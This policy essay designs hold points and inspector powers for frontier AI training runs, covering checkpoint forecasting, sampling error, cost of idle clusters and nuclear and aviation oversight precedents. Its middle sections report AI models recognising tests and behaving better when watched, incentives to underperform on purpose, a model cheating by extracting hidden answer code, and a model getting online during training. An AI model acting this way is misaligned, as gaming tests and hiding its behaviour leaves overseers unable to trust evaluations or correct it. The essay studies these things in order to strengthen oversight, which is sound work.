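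Reinforcement learning is harder to allow for. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that a checkpoint's performance after reinforcement learning broadly tracked its pass@k beforehand, which is the share of problems it solved at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.95³²). Evaluators should therefore record rare successes as well as the average success rate, because reinforcement learning may make those successes reliable.

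Predicting which problems will improve is much less certain. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared two predictors: the best signal from the raw model, and the gains in a checkpoint from another post-training run on the same base. On two base models, the checkpoint's gains had correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 with the gains in the new run, against 0.36 and 0.17 for the raw signal. With independent samples of the base model's answers, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. Post-training a branch therefore gives a better prediction than the raw model does, but even a correlation of 0.52 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in gains.

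Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained chess models of up to a billion parameters and found that pretraining error predicted performance after reinforcement learning well. A 1-billion-parameter maths model showed the same pattern. But models with more pretraining also improved faster under reinforcement learning, so a trial on the day-29 branch would underestimate both the later model's starting performance and how quickly it learns.

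Small programs called probes may help between holds. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained them to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would get a task right. Given one task the model solved and one it failed, a probe trained on an early checkpoint picked the solved one about 75 percent of the time, even when used on the final model. A probe can serve as a light test that takes little compute, but it needs the later model's internal activity, so it can't forecast what a model will do before that model exists.

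For the allowance in step 5, *No Second Run* offers a simple formula. It found that for most models, scores in a given subject rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the fine-tuning data:

s(N) = b + k × log₁₀(N / N₀)

Here b is the score after a first amount of data N₀, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. Suppose the day-29 branch solves 70 of 200 hacking tasks (35 percent) and gained 6 points for each tenfold increase during its light post-training. The developer plans 100 times as much post-training for the finished model.

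| | Points |
|---|---|
| Branch score | 35 |
| Sampling margin on 200 tasks | 7 |
| Full post-training, two tenfold increases | 12 |
| More pretraining and mid-training, to day 70 | 3 |
| Cautious estimate for the finished model | 57 |

The score of 35 is below the warning level of 40, but the estimate is above the danger level of 50. Adding every allowance in full is pessimistic, but an estimate made by extrapolating a curve 100-fold could be too high or too low, particularly when the extrapolation goes from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. SII and Xinxu AI used their two pilot runs to find problems and chose not to extrapolate scores from them.

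### What 40 percent on 200 tasks means

Suppose instead that the branch solves 80 of the 200 tasks, or 40 percent, and the licence sets a limit of 45. Another 200 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points

and the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7 points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 47 percent, so the model has not clearly respected the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 45 would score 40 or less about 9 percent of the time.

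| Tasks | Margin on a score of 40% | Highest score clearly below 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 points | 32% |
| 200 | 6.8 points | 38% |
| 800 | 3.4 points | 41.5% |
| 3,200 | 1.7 points | 43.3% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, and the hardest tasks take the most work to write. Only five of METR's 228 software tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. A model that solves two of those five could have a true success rate from 5 to 85 percent.

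This also weakens the growth trigger in the hybrid plan. In that example, the score rose from 24 to 35 in a week, more than the 7-point maximum assumed in the licence. With 200 fresh tasks each time, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so the true rise could have been as little as 2 points or as much as 20. Using the same tasks twice would narrow the range but make the answers more likely to leak into training.

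Adding tasks to a test does not remove the noise in scores from one checkpoint to the next. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a training method improved a small model's grammar. The method seemed to raise the score by 2.93 points at one checkpoint, but averaged over six checkpoints it lowered the score by 0.28. At a hold, evaluators should test a few neighbouring checkpoints or their average, so that the decision doesn't depend on exactly when the developer saved a checkpoint.

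Testing at several holds raises a problem familiar from clinical trials, where each extra look at the data adds another chance of error. The hybrid plan has three holds. For all three margins to be right 95 percent of the time, each must be right about 98.3 percent of the time if the errors are independent, which widens the margin on a score of 40 percent from 6.8 to 8.3 points. If the licence lets training continue only when the whole range is below the limit, the highest passing score on 200 tasks falls from 38 to 36.5 percent, and more safe runs stop. If it stops training only when the whole range is above the limit, the wider margin lets more of the dangerous models through. I would use the first rule where a mistake could be catastrophic, and add tasks to limit the false stops.

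### When the model recognises the test

A larger sample does not help if the model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. OpenAI tracked how often its o3 model recognised alignment tests during an experimental stretch of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of answers in which the model recognised such a test in its written reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The training included no alignment tests, so the model had not learned to do this by practising on them. OpenAI first reported on the run with Apollo Research in September 2025 and discussed it again in March 2026.

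Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 2 percent of tests, it would misbehave in 9.8 percent of all tests. If it recognised 20.6 percent, that rate would fall to 7.9 percent, enough to meet a limit of 8 percent, though the model would behave no better in real use. Actual behavior is less clear-cut, since OpenAI found that misbehavior stayed common in several tests where the model often reasoned about how someone might be grading it.

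The finding matters less for a hacking score, because recognition of this kind stayed at zero in tests of capability. But one of the alignment tests closely resembles a hold point, because the model learns that scoring above a set level on a quiz will block its release. Recognition rose during training in that version of the test, but not in one where a low score would block release. In the version where a high score blocks release, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent by the time OpenAI released o3. A licence with a published pass mark could create the same incentive to score low.

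An early hold would probably miss this problem. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that the last pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 3 mentioned being tested in about 1.2 percent of its reasoning. The rate was much higher after supervised fine-tuning, fell at the next stage and then rose about 1.5-fold during reinforcement learning. They trace much of the first rise to the fine-tuning data, in which the answers were written by another model. In a sample of that data on safety topics, 21 percent mentioned a test. Evaluators who build a branch could accidentally train the model to do the same, so they should check their fine-tuning data for mentions of testing.

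A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked at internal activity instead of written reasoning and found signs of test recognition already in the Olmo base models. Models may also stop mentioning tests they recognize. In one of OpenAI's tests, reasoning about oversight and reward fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent between the experimental training and release, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had improved or had learned not to write such reasoning down.

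The reviewing body can at least choose tests that are hard for models to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models identify a given benchmark as a test. A licence could require that measurement alongside every behavioural score, and specify that a pass is inconclusive if recognition is above a level set in advance.

### One model with three time horizons

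METR (2026) ran into a different problem in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a finished OpenAI model. METR measures a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it dug out hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

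| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

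A pass mark of 40 hours would have let this model through under the first rule and stopped it under the others. The licence therefore has to specify how to score cheating before anyone sees the results, or the developer and the reviewing body will each argue for the rule that suits them. METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for measuring ordinary software work. In a hacking test it could hide the most important result, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has demonstrated hacking ability. I would have evaluators report such attempts separately and let an attempt alone trigger a hold.

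### What a result can justify

Most of these problems make a model look weaker than it is. The branch had a short decay and little post-training, its testers were in a hurry, and it may have deliberately underperformed. Leaked answers, cheating or luck can inflate a score, but evaluators can check for those within days by reading the transcripts and setting new tasks. Suppose the branch passes those checks and scores 58 percent, with a range whose bottom is 51, against a danger level of 50. The reviewing body then has good grounds to stop the run until the precautions improve, without forecasting anything.

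Relying on a low score requires much more trust. Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases in which a system counts as safe because its developer couldn't find problems just before deployment. They point out that the safety case for an aircraft also rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development. They also criticise splitting the argument into separate parts, such as a safety case for pretraining alone. Staged approval risks the same problem. One answer is to keep a single safety case for the whole run and update it at each hold. It would cover the data, security and containment, which inspectors can check whatever the model scores.

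Low scores can still support a limited permission to continue. METR had concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks, and it relied on this conclusion when assessing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the newer model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and found no important changes in its design or training incentives. The model in the example run would change much more after day 29, because mid-training and all of its reinforcement learning would still be ahead.

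Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a way to limit such a permission. Their example allows for a year of better prompting and tools, and for extra training worth 10 percent of the pretraining compute. After that, the developer needs a new safety case. On day 29 of the example run, 10 percent more compute would last only until day 32, but the next hold is on day 70. The reviewing body would have to either allow for 140 percent more compute, a much bolder judgement, or ask for updates along the way.

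A hacking score would not reveal misbehavior like that of the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and clean results on behavior may become harder to trust. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough to be noticed, and said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A sensible clearance on day 29 would therefore state only that the evaluators found no clear warning, list the precautions that must stay in place, and expire at the next hold.

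## What it costs to hold a training cluster idle during review

Building and testing a branch of the day-29 checkpoint takes evaluators days or weeks, and the developer pays for its cluster throughout. The 100,000 accelerators in the example run cost $6 million a day whether they train or wait. The total bill depends on the number of holds, the length of each review and how much of the cluster the developer can use for something else:

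cost = h × d × c × s + h × r

Here h is the number of holds, d the days per hold, c the cluster's daily cost, s the share of its capacity wasted, and r the cost of each restart.

Excluding restarts, three seven-day holds cost 3 × 7 × $6 million = $126 million if the whole cluster stands idle (s = 1), or 23 percent of the $540 million run. If 80 percent of the cluster does equally valuable work during the holds, the cost falls to about $25 million (s = 0.2). If that work is worth only half as much per hour as the training, it recovers 40 percent of the cluster's value, and the cost is about $76 million (s = 0.6).

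| Length of each of three reviews | All idle | 80% does work worth half as much | 80% does equally valuable work | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $54 million (10% of the run) | $32 million | $11 million | 9 days |
| 7 days | $126 million (23%) | $76 million | $25 million | 21 days |
| 14 days | $252 million (47%) | $151 million | $50 million | 42 days |
| 30 days | $540 million (100%) | $324 million | $108 million | 90 days |

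Running other jobs on the chips during a hold lowers the cost but doesn't shorten the delay. The hybrid plan would cost less than the figure in the table, because its third hold comes on day 90, when training is over and the cluster can start another job. Only the holds on days 29 and 70 would interrupt the run, at a cost of $84 million if the whole cluster sat idle.

The percentages depend on the length of the run but not on the price of the chips, because a higher price raises the cost of training and waiting in the same proportion. If faster accelerators finished the example run in 42 days, the same 21 idle days would add 50 percent to its cost. Reviews of a fixed length therefore add a larger percentage to the cost of a run as clusters get faster.

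### Rent, hardware, power and staff

The assumed rent of $2.50 an hour is now a little low even for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts actual deals in mid-October at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 the same month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. For the newer B300, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rental price of $10.85 an hour in late November.

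| Price per accelerator-hour | 100,000 accelerators for a day | 21 idle days |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (example run) | $6.0 million | $126 million |
| $2.74 (H100, actual deals) | $6.6 million | $138 million |
| $3.53 (H100, advertised) | $8.5 million | $178 million |
| $4.50 (H100, Nebius) | $10.8 million | $227 million |
| $10.85 (B300) | $26.0 million | $547 million |

A developer with a long contract for 100,000 chips would probably pay less than the advertised prices, but such contracts rarely let it stop paying during a hold. Anthropic told investors that about 80 percent of at least $518 billion in planned spending on computing was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

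A developer that owns its cluster pays mainly for the hardware. In a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year. Servers make up 60 percent of that, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Electricity is only about 7 percent, or $590 million, at the prices and usage in the model. Switching everything off would therefore save at most about $420,000 of the example run's $6 million a day. The actual saving would be smaller, because idle chips still draw some power and a supply contract may set a minimum charge.

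The value that hardware loses during a hold depends on the hardware's useful life. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* reports that big technology companies write off much of their AI equipment over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry thinks they assume too long a life. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which depreciates by $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. For 100,000 such chips, depreciation during a 21-day hold would be about $58 million with a four-year life or $29 million with an eight-year life.

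Both figures are far below the $126 million in rent, and the rent is the better measure of what a hold costs. Depreciation continues whether or not the chips are working, while a hold takes away the work they could have done. Rent and depreciation have also diverged. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose 35 percent between January and the autumn of 2026, and that even six-year-old A100s cost more than at the start of the year. An owner that looked only at its accounts would therefore underestimate the cost of waiting, though adding depreciation to the rent would count the same hardware twice.

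Salaries matter less than computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went on computing for research and $2.7 billion on computing for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. If 200 people on the example run each cost $1 million a year and had nothing to do for 21 days, the developer would lose $11.5 million. In practice, these staff could analyse results, fix faults or prepare data for the next stage.

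### Stopping and restarting

Some of the routine stops in a large training run are deliberate. Llama 3's training run, on about 16,000 accelerators, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Operators planned 47 of them, almost one a day, for maintenance or to change the run's configuration or data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the project, the cluster still spent over 90 percent of the time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

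Meta has since trained on much larger clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate a failure every 18 minutes at this scale. Restarting the whole cluster each time takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. Their method restarts only the group of machines with the fault while the others keep training, which cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises useful time to 80 percent.

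At one failure every 18 minutes, the example run would have about 7,200 failures in 90 days. A job on 32,000 accelerators had a lower rate, 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, the example run would have about 2,600, assuming eight accelerators per server. Three seven-day holds would add little to the number of stops, but they would take 21 days, more than the 18 days (20 percent of a 90-day run) that failures would take up even with the new method.

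At a planned hold, the developer saves the training state just before stopping, so it loses almost no work. Ten minutes of restarting costs about $42,000 in the example run, or $125,000 for three holds. A capability-triggered hold might come between saves. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, cites a common practice of saving every 100 steps, at about 20 seconds per step. On that schedule, a sudden stop would lose an average of 17 minutes of work, worth about $70,000, and at most 33 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured an average loss of about an hour per stop over 23 abnormal stops on a cluster of 504 accelerators. Losing an hour of the example run would cost $250,000.

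Restarting after a week may take longer than recovering from a fault, especially if the cluster has been doing other work. Engineers may have to reinstall software and find machines that have started to give wrong results. Meta's investigations of numerical errors took from several hours to several days. Allowing half a day for each restart would add $9 million for three holds, which is noticeable but small compared with the $126 million cost of the idle time itself.

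Sudden stops can also strain the power grid. During Llama 3 training, power use sometimes jumped or fell by tens of megawatts when the whole job started or stopped. With a planned hold, the developer can warn the grid operator and reduce the load gradually.

### What three weeks are worth

For a company with fast-growing sales, the delay may cost far more than the idle chips. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the 12 months to August 2026. Suppose a 21-day hold had delayed all of that growth by 21 days. At that growth rate, revenue rises about 6.7 percent in three weeks, so OpenAI would have been earning about 6.3 percent less at any given time. At $40 billion a year, the loss would be $2.5 billion a year, or 20 times the rent on the idle cluster.

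That assumption is extreme, because one training run does not account for all of a company's growth. But even if only 5 percent of the growth depended on finishing the run on time, the delay would cost as much as the rent.

A late model also loses fewer sales when the developer already has more customers than it can serve. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that disappointing and attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', but the company evidently kept growing despite falling behind for a few months.

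A delay can also reduce a developer's lead. In early 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A three-week delay would remove about a sixth of that lead if the developers of open models did not have to wait too. Leading American companies are often closer to one another, so the same delay could change which of them is ahead.

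### Ways to cut the cost

The simplest way to save money is to book reviewers before the run starts, so that the cluster does not have to wait for a free team. Booking ahead barely weakens the protection that review provides, but the date will be approximate. If the example run trained 5 percent slower than planned, it would reach its first hold about a day and a half late. The reviewing body would also need a spare team for capability-triggered holds, which nobody can schedule in advance, and it would have to resist approving a checkpoint just because the next developer's slot was about to begin.

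Another option is to test a copy of the checkpoint while training continues, which turns the hold point into a witness point. The cluster would lose no time, but in seven days it would do another 2.4 × 10^25 operations, giving the model 24 percent more training than the copy under test. The licence would need a lower warning level to compensate, and more harmless runs would then trigger it. With weekly tests and scores that can rise by a point a day, the level would be 36 percent instead of the 43 percent that is safe when training stops for the review.

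The regulator could instead let the developer continue at its own risk, provided nobody uses the later checkpoints until the reviewers have cleared the earlier one. If they reject it, the developer deletes the later work. A week of training puts $42 million at risk, but if reviewers reject one checkpoint in 20, the average loss is $2.1 million. Stopping would cost $42 million every time, so almost any developer would choose to continue.

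Continuing to train during review gives up more protection than it seems to. A stronger model would exist before anyone had approved it, and a thief could steal it. The developer could not completely seal the later checkpoints either, because the training system would have to reload them after hardware failures, perhaps dozens of times a day. Reviewers might also find it harder to refuse approval once the developer had spent another $42 million. Continuing is most defensible during pretraining, when the model only predicts text. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in its training environment, which is how OpenAI's model got onto the internet in September.

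A developer can recover much of the money by using the cluster to serve customers while the training run is fully stopped. Companies already shift computing capacity between uses. Anthropic treats it as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and buys short-term capacity, usually at a higher price, when demand exceeds its supply. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at a data centre where it also rented capacity to Anthropic, according to a filing quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI continued smaller runs while its largest was on hold in August.

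The market could probably absorb the spare chips too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in the spring of 2026, customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. But a one-week hold is too short for many rental contracts. Some training hardware is also less suited to serving models. Google's latest AI chips, for example, come in separate versions for the two tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026).

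This option reduces protection only slightly, as long as the licence limits the cluster to serving models that have passed their reviews and inspectors can check compliance.

If all developers paused at the same time, none would lose ground to the others, though each would still pay for its idle chips. Zvi reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that slowing down makes sense only across the industry, although the company unilaterally delayed its next run a month later. Shared pause dates would strain reviewers, because every checkpoint would arrive at once, and would interrupt some runs mid-stage. A developer outside the agreement could use the pause to catch up.

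A regulator could combine these methods in the hybrid plan. On day 29 the developer would continue training at its own risk, which would cost $2.1 million on average. On day 70, before reinforcement learning, training would stop for seven days while 80 percent of the cluster served customers. This pause would cost $8.4 million. After day 90 the accelerators would move to other work while reviewers examined the finished model. The total is about $10.5 million, or 2 percent of the run's cost, before restart costs. Staff would get the model 14 days later than without the holds, and for a week early in the run, a stronger, unreviewed model would exist.

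### Rich and poor developers

Anthropic could easily afford the holds. By Zvi's account, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Epoch AI puts its spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, $126 million would pay for about 28 hours of computing.

A start-up with $700 million and one model to train would have $160 million left after paying $540 million for the example run, and three idle weeks would cost it $126 million of that. It would also have fewer ways to use its cluster during the holds. A large developer that kept 80 percent of its chips busy with equally valuable work would pay $25 million for the same holds. If the start-up rents its cluster for exactly 90 days, the holds could extend training beyond the lease, and another customer may already have booked the machines.

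Supporters of holds can point out that richer companies lose more dollars from the delay itself, since a company earning $40 billion a year has far more sales to postpone. But that doesn't help a start-up that runs out of money, and a start-up also needs to launch before its rivals do.

A compute threshold protects the smallest developers. *Olmo 3* cost about $2.75 million to train, and 21 idle days on its 1,024 accelerators would have added about $1 million, but it used far too little computing power to reach a first hold at 10^26 operations. Start-ups above the threshold would benefit most from a firm limit on how long a review can take. Cloud companies could also agree to resell a held cluster for the week and credit the developer with the proceeds, if they guaranteed to return it when the reviewers cleared the run.

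## Who may clear a hold point: resident inspectors and delegated authority

A firm review deadline helps only if someone with the power to decide is available before it passes. The quickest arrangement would be for an official stationed at the developer to clear the hold, but that official would also face the most pressure from the developer.

A reviewing body can observe a run, stop it, clear a hold, and change the criteria for clearance. The law can give these powers to different people, and it probably should, because mistakes in using them do different amounts of damage. If an inspector wrongly stops the example run for three days, the developer loses $18 million of accelerator time and then resumes the run. If the inspector wrongly clears a hold, the run may produce a dangerous model, which a thief may copy. A bad change to the criteria affects every later run as well.

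### Nuclear inspectors who work at the plant

American nuclear inspectors once worked mainly from regional offices and visited plants from time to time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorized resident inspectors in 1977 so that inspectors could see more of a plant's daily work, and expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It now assigns at least two to each plant. They may spend no more than seven years at one site, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

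NRC regulations give these inspectors "immediate unfettered access" to the plant, equivalent to that of regular employees, once they pass the usual identity and safety checks. The company must provide them with a rent-free private office, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

Formal orders come from senior NRC officials, so a resident inspector cannot order a reactor to shut down. This works partly because the plant's licence lists conditions under which the operator must shut the reactor down, often within hours, and the inspector checks that the operator complies.

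Headquarters can also make the wrong decision. In autumn 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks at the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection by the end of the year. The company offered to stop in mid-February instead, and the NRC agreed. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had accepted the delay largely to spare the company money. The resident inspectors had not recognised the corrosion either.

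Mining offers a precedent for giving on-site inspectors stronger powers. A US federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must immediately order people out of the affected area, and does not need approval from headquarters first. The order stands until an inspector finds that the danger has gone.

### Continuous inspection by an international agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. At a large plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, occasional visits could miss a diversion, so the agency keeps inspectors there continuously while the plant operates. Its standard agreement caps routine inspection at such a plant at

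30 × √E person-days a year

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput of nuclear material, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms a year, which allows roughly 2,700 person-days. That is enough for two or three inspectors on each of three daily shifts. An ordinary power reactor gets at most 50 person-days a year.

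Continuous presence at a training run would take fewer people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one inspector on duty at all times takes about five people, allowing for leave and training. Covering five frontier developers, each with one large cluster, would take about 25.

IAEA inspectors can measure, take samples and apply seals, but they cannot stop a plant. A state can also refuse particular inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. Findings go through the director general to a board of 35 countries, which can report a state to the UN Security Council. Iran's undeclared nuclear sites became public in August 2002, but the board did not formally find the country in non-compliance until September 2005 and did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006. A board that works at this speed could set criteria for future runs, but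 it could not decide what happens to a 90-day run already under way.

### When the manufacturer's staff act for the regulator

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers set up units whose employees approve some of the work on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members at the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised it.

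Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to low-speed flight, but important FAA officials did not know the full extent of these changes. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess it independently.

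In its final report of September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had conflicts of interest and sometimes failed to pass on important information. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

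Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit and review the assumptions behind safety-critical features before delegating work on them. The law also forbids the company to interfere with the unit's members. Separately, the FAA took over the final certification of each new 737 MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to certify some aircraft again, but only in alternate weeks, which lets the FAA compare Boeing's checks with its own.

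The MCAS case also suggests that an inspector should refer any significant change in a training run to headquarters, as well as any failed test. Suppose the inspector at the example run checks criteria written for a planned data mix, but the developer has since added a large batch of hacking exercises. The model may meet every criterion even though the criteria no longer cover the most important risk.

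### What evaluators could see in 2026

AI companies began to admit embedded evaluators in 2026, but so far these evaluators have only the first of the four powers. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while AI companies choose their evaluators and set the terms.

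The Indian Express reports that in September Amodei promised evaluators desks, access badges, company laptops and much the same permissions as internal risk teams. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this arrangement conflicts with an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

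Anthropic came closer to its promise on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish.

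Redactions can hide much of the evidence behind an assessment. In a separate study from the same autumn, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

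METR was still able to disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. The example run, begun on 15 July, would have finished about three weeks before the review came out. At a hold point, an inspector with the same doubts would have to raise them before training continued.

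OpenAI admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including its checkpoints, and set its own priorities within the agreed access. This is close to the work an evaluator would do at a hold point.

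The terms are much tighter than Altman's pledge suggested. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares the terms for Transluce and two other evaluators with the rules for nuclear inspectors.

| | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
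| Length of stay | Up to 7 years | Promised as ongoing | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Contact with staff | As the inspector chooses | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; others through OpenAI | Approved researchers |
| Limits on publication | Set by law and the NRC | Narrow redactions | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
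| Can stop the work | No | No | No | No |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for assessors also asked for time to fix problems before publication. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but at a hold point the reviewing body would need to hear about the flaw at once.

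Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire turned down. A public inspector would normally have to declare a much smaller interest than that.

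Short visits can still turn up serious problems. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks. But the team that investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers'. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) An inspector who already knew the systems would have needed less time to find the relevant records.

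Inspectors are a security risk too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An inspector with access to unreleased checkpoints would be a more valuable target.

### Dividing the powers

None of these precedents can simply be copied for AI, but together they suggest how to divide the powers:

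| Power | Inspector on site | Headquarters | Multinational board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | At all times | All records on request | Regular reports |
| Stop | Up to 72 hours | Longer, or for good | Disputes between states |
| Clear a hold | If the run meets all criteria | Any exception | Disputes between states |
| Change the criteria | No | Corrections to faulty tests | Danger levels and other limits |

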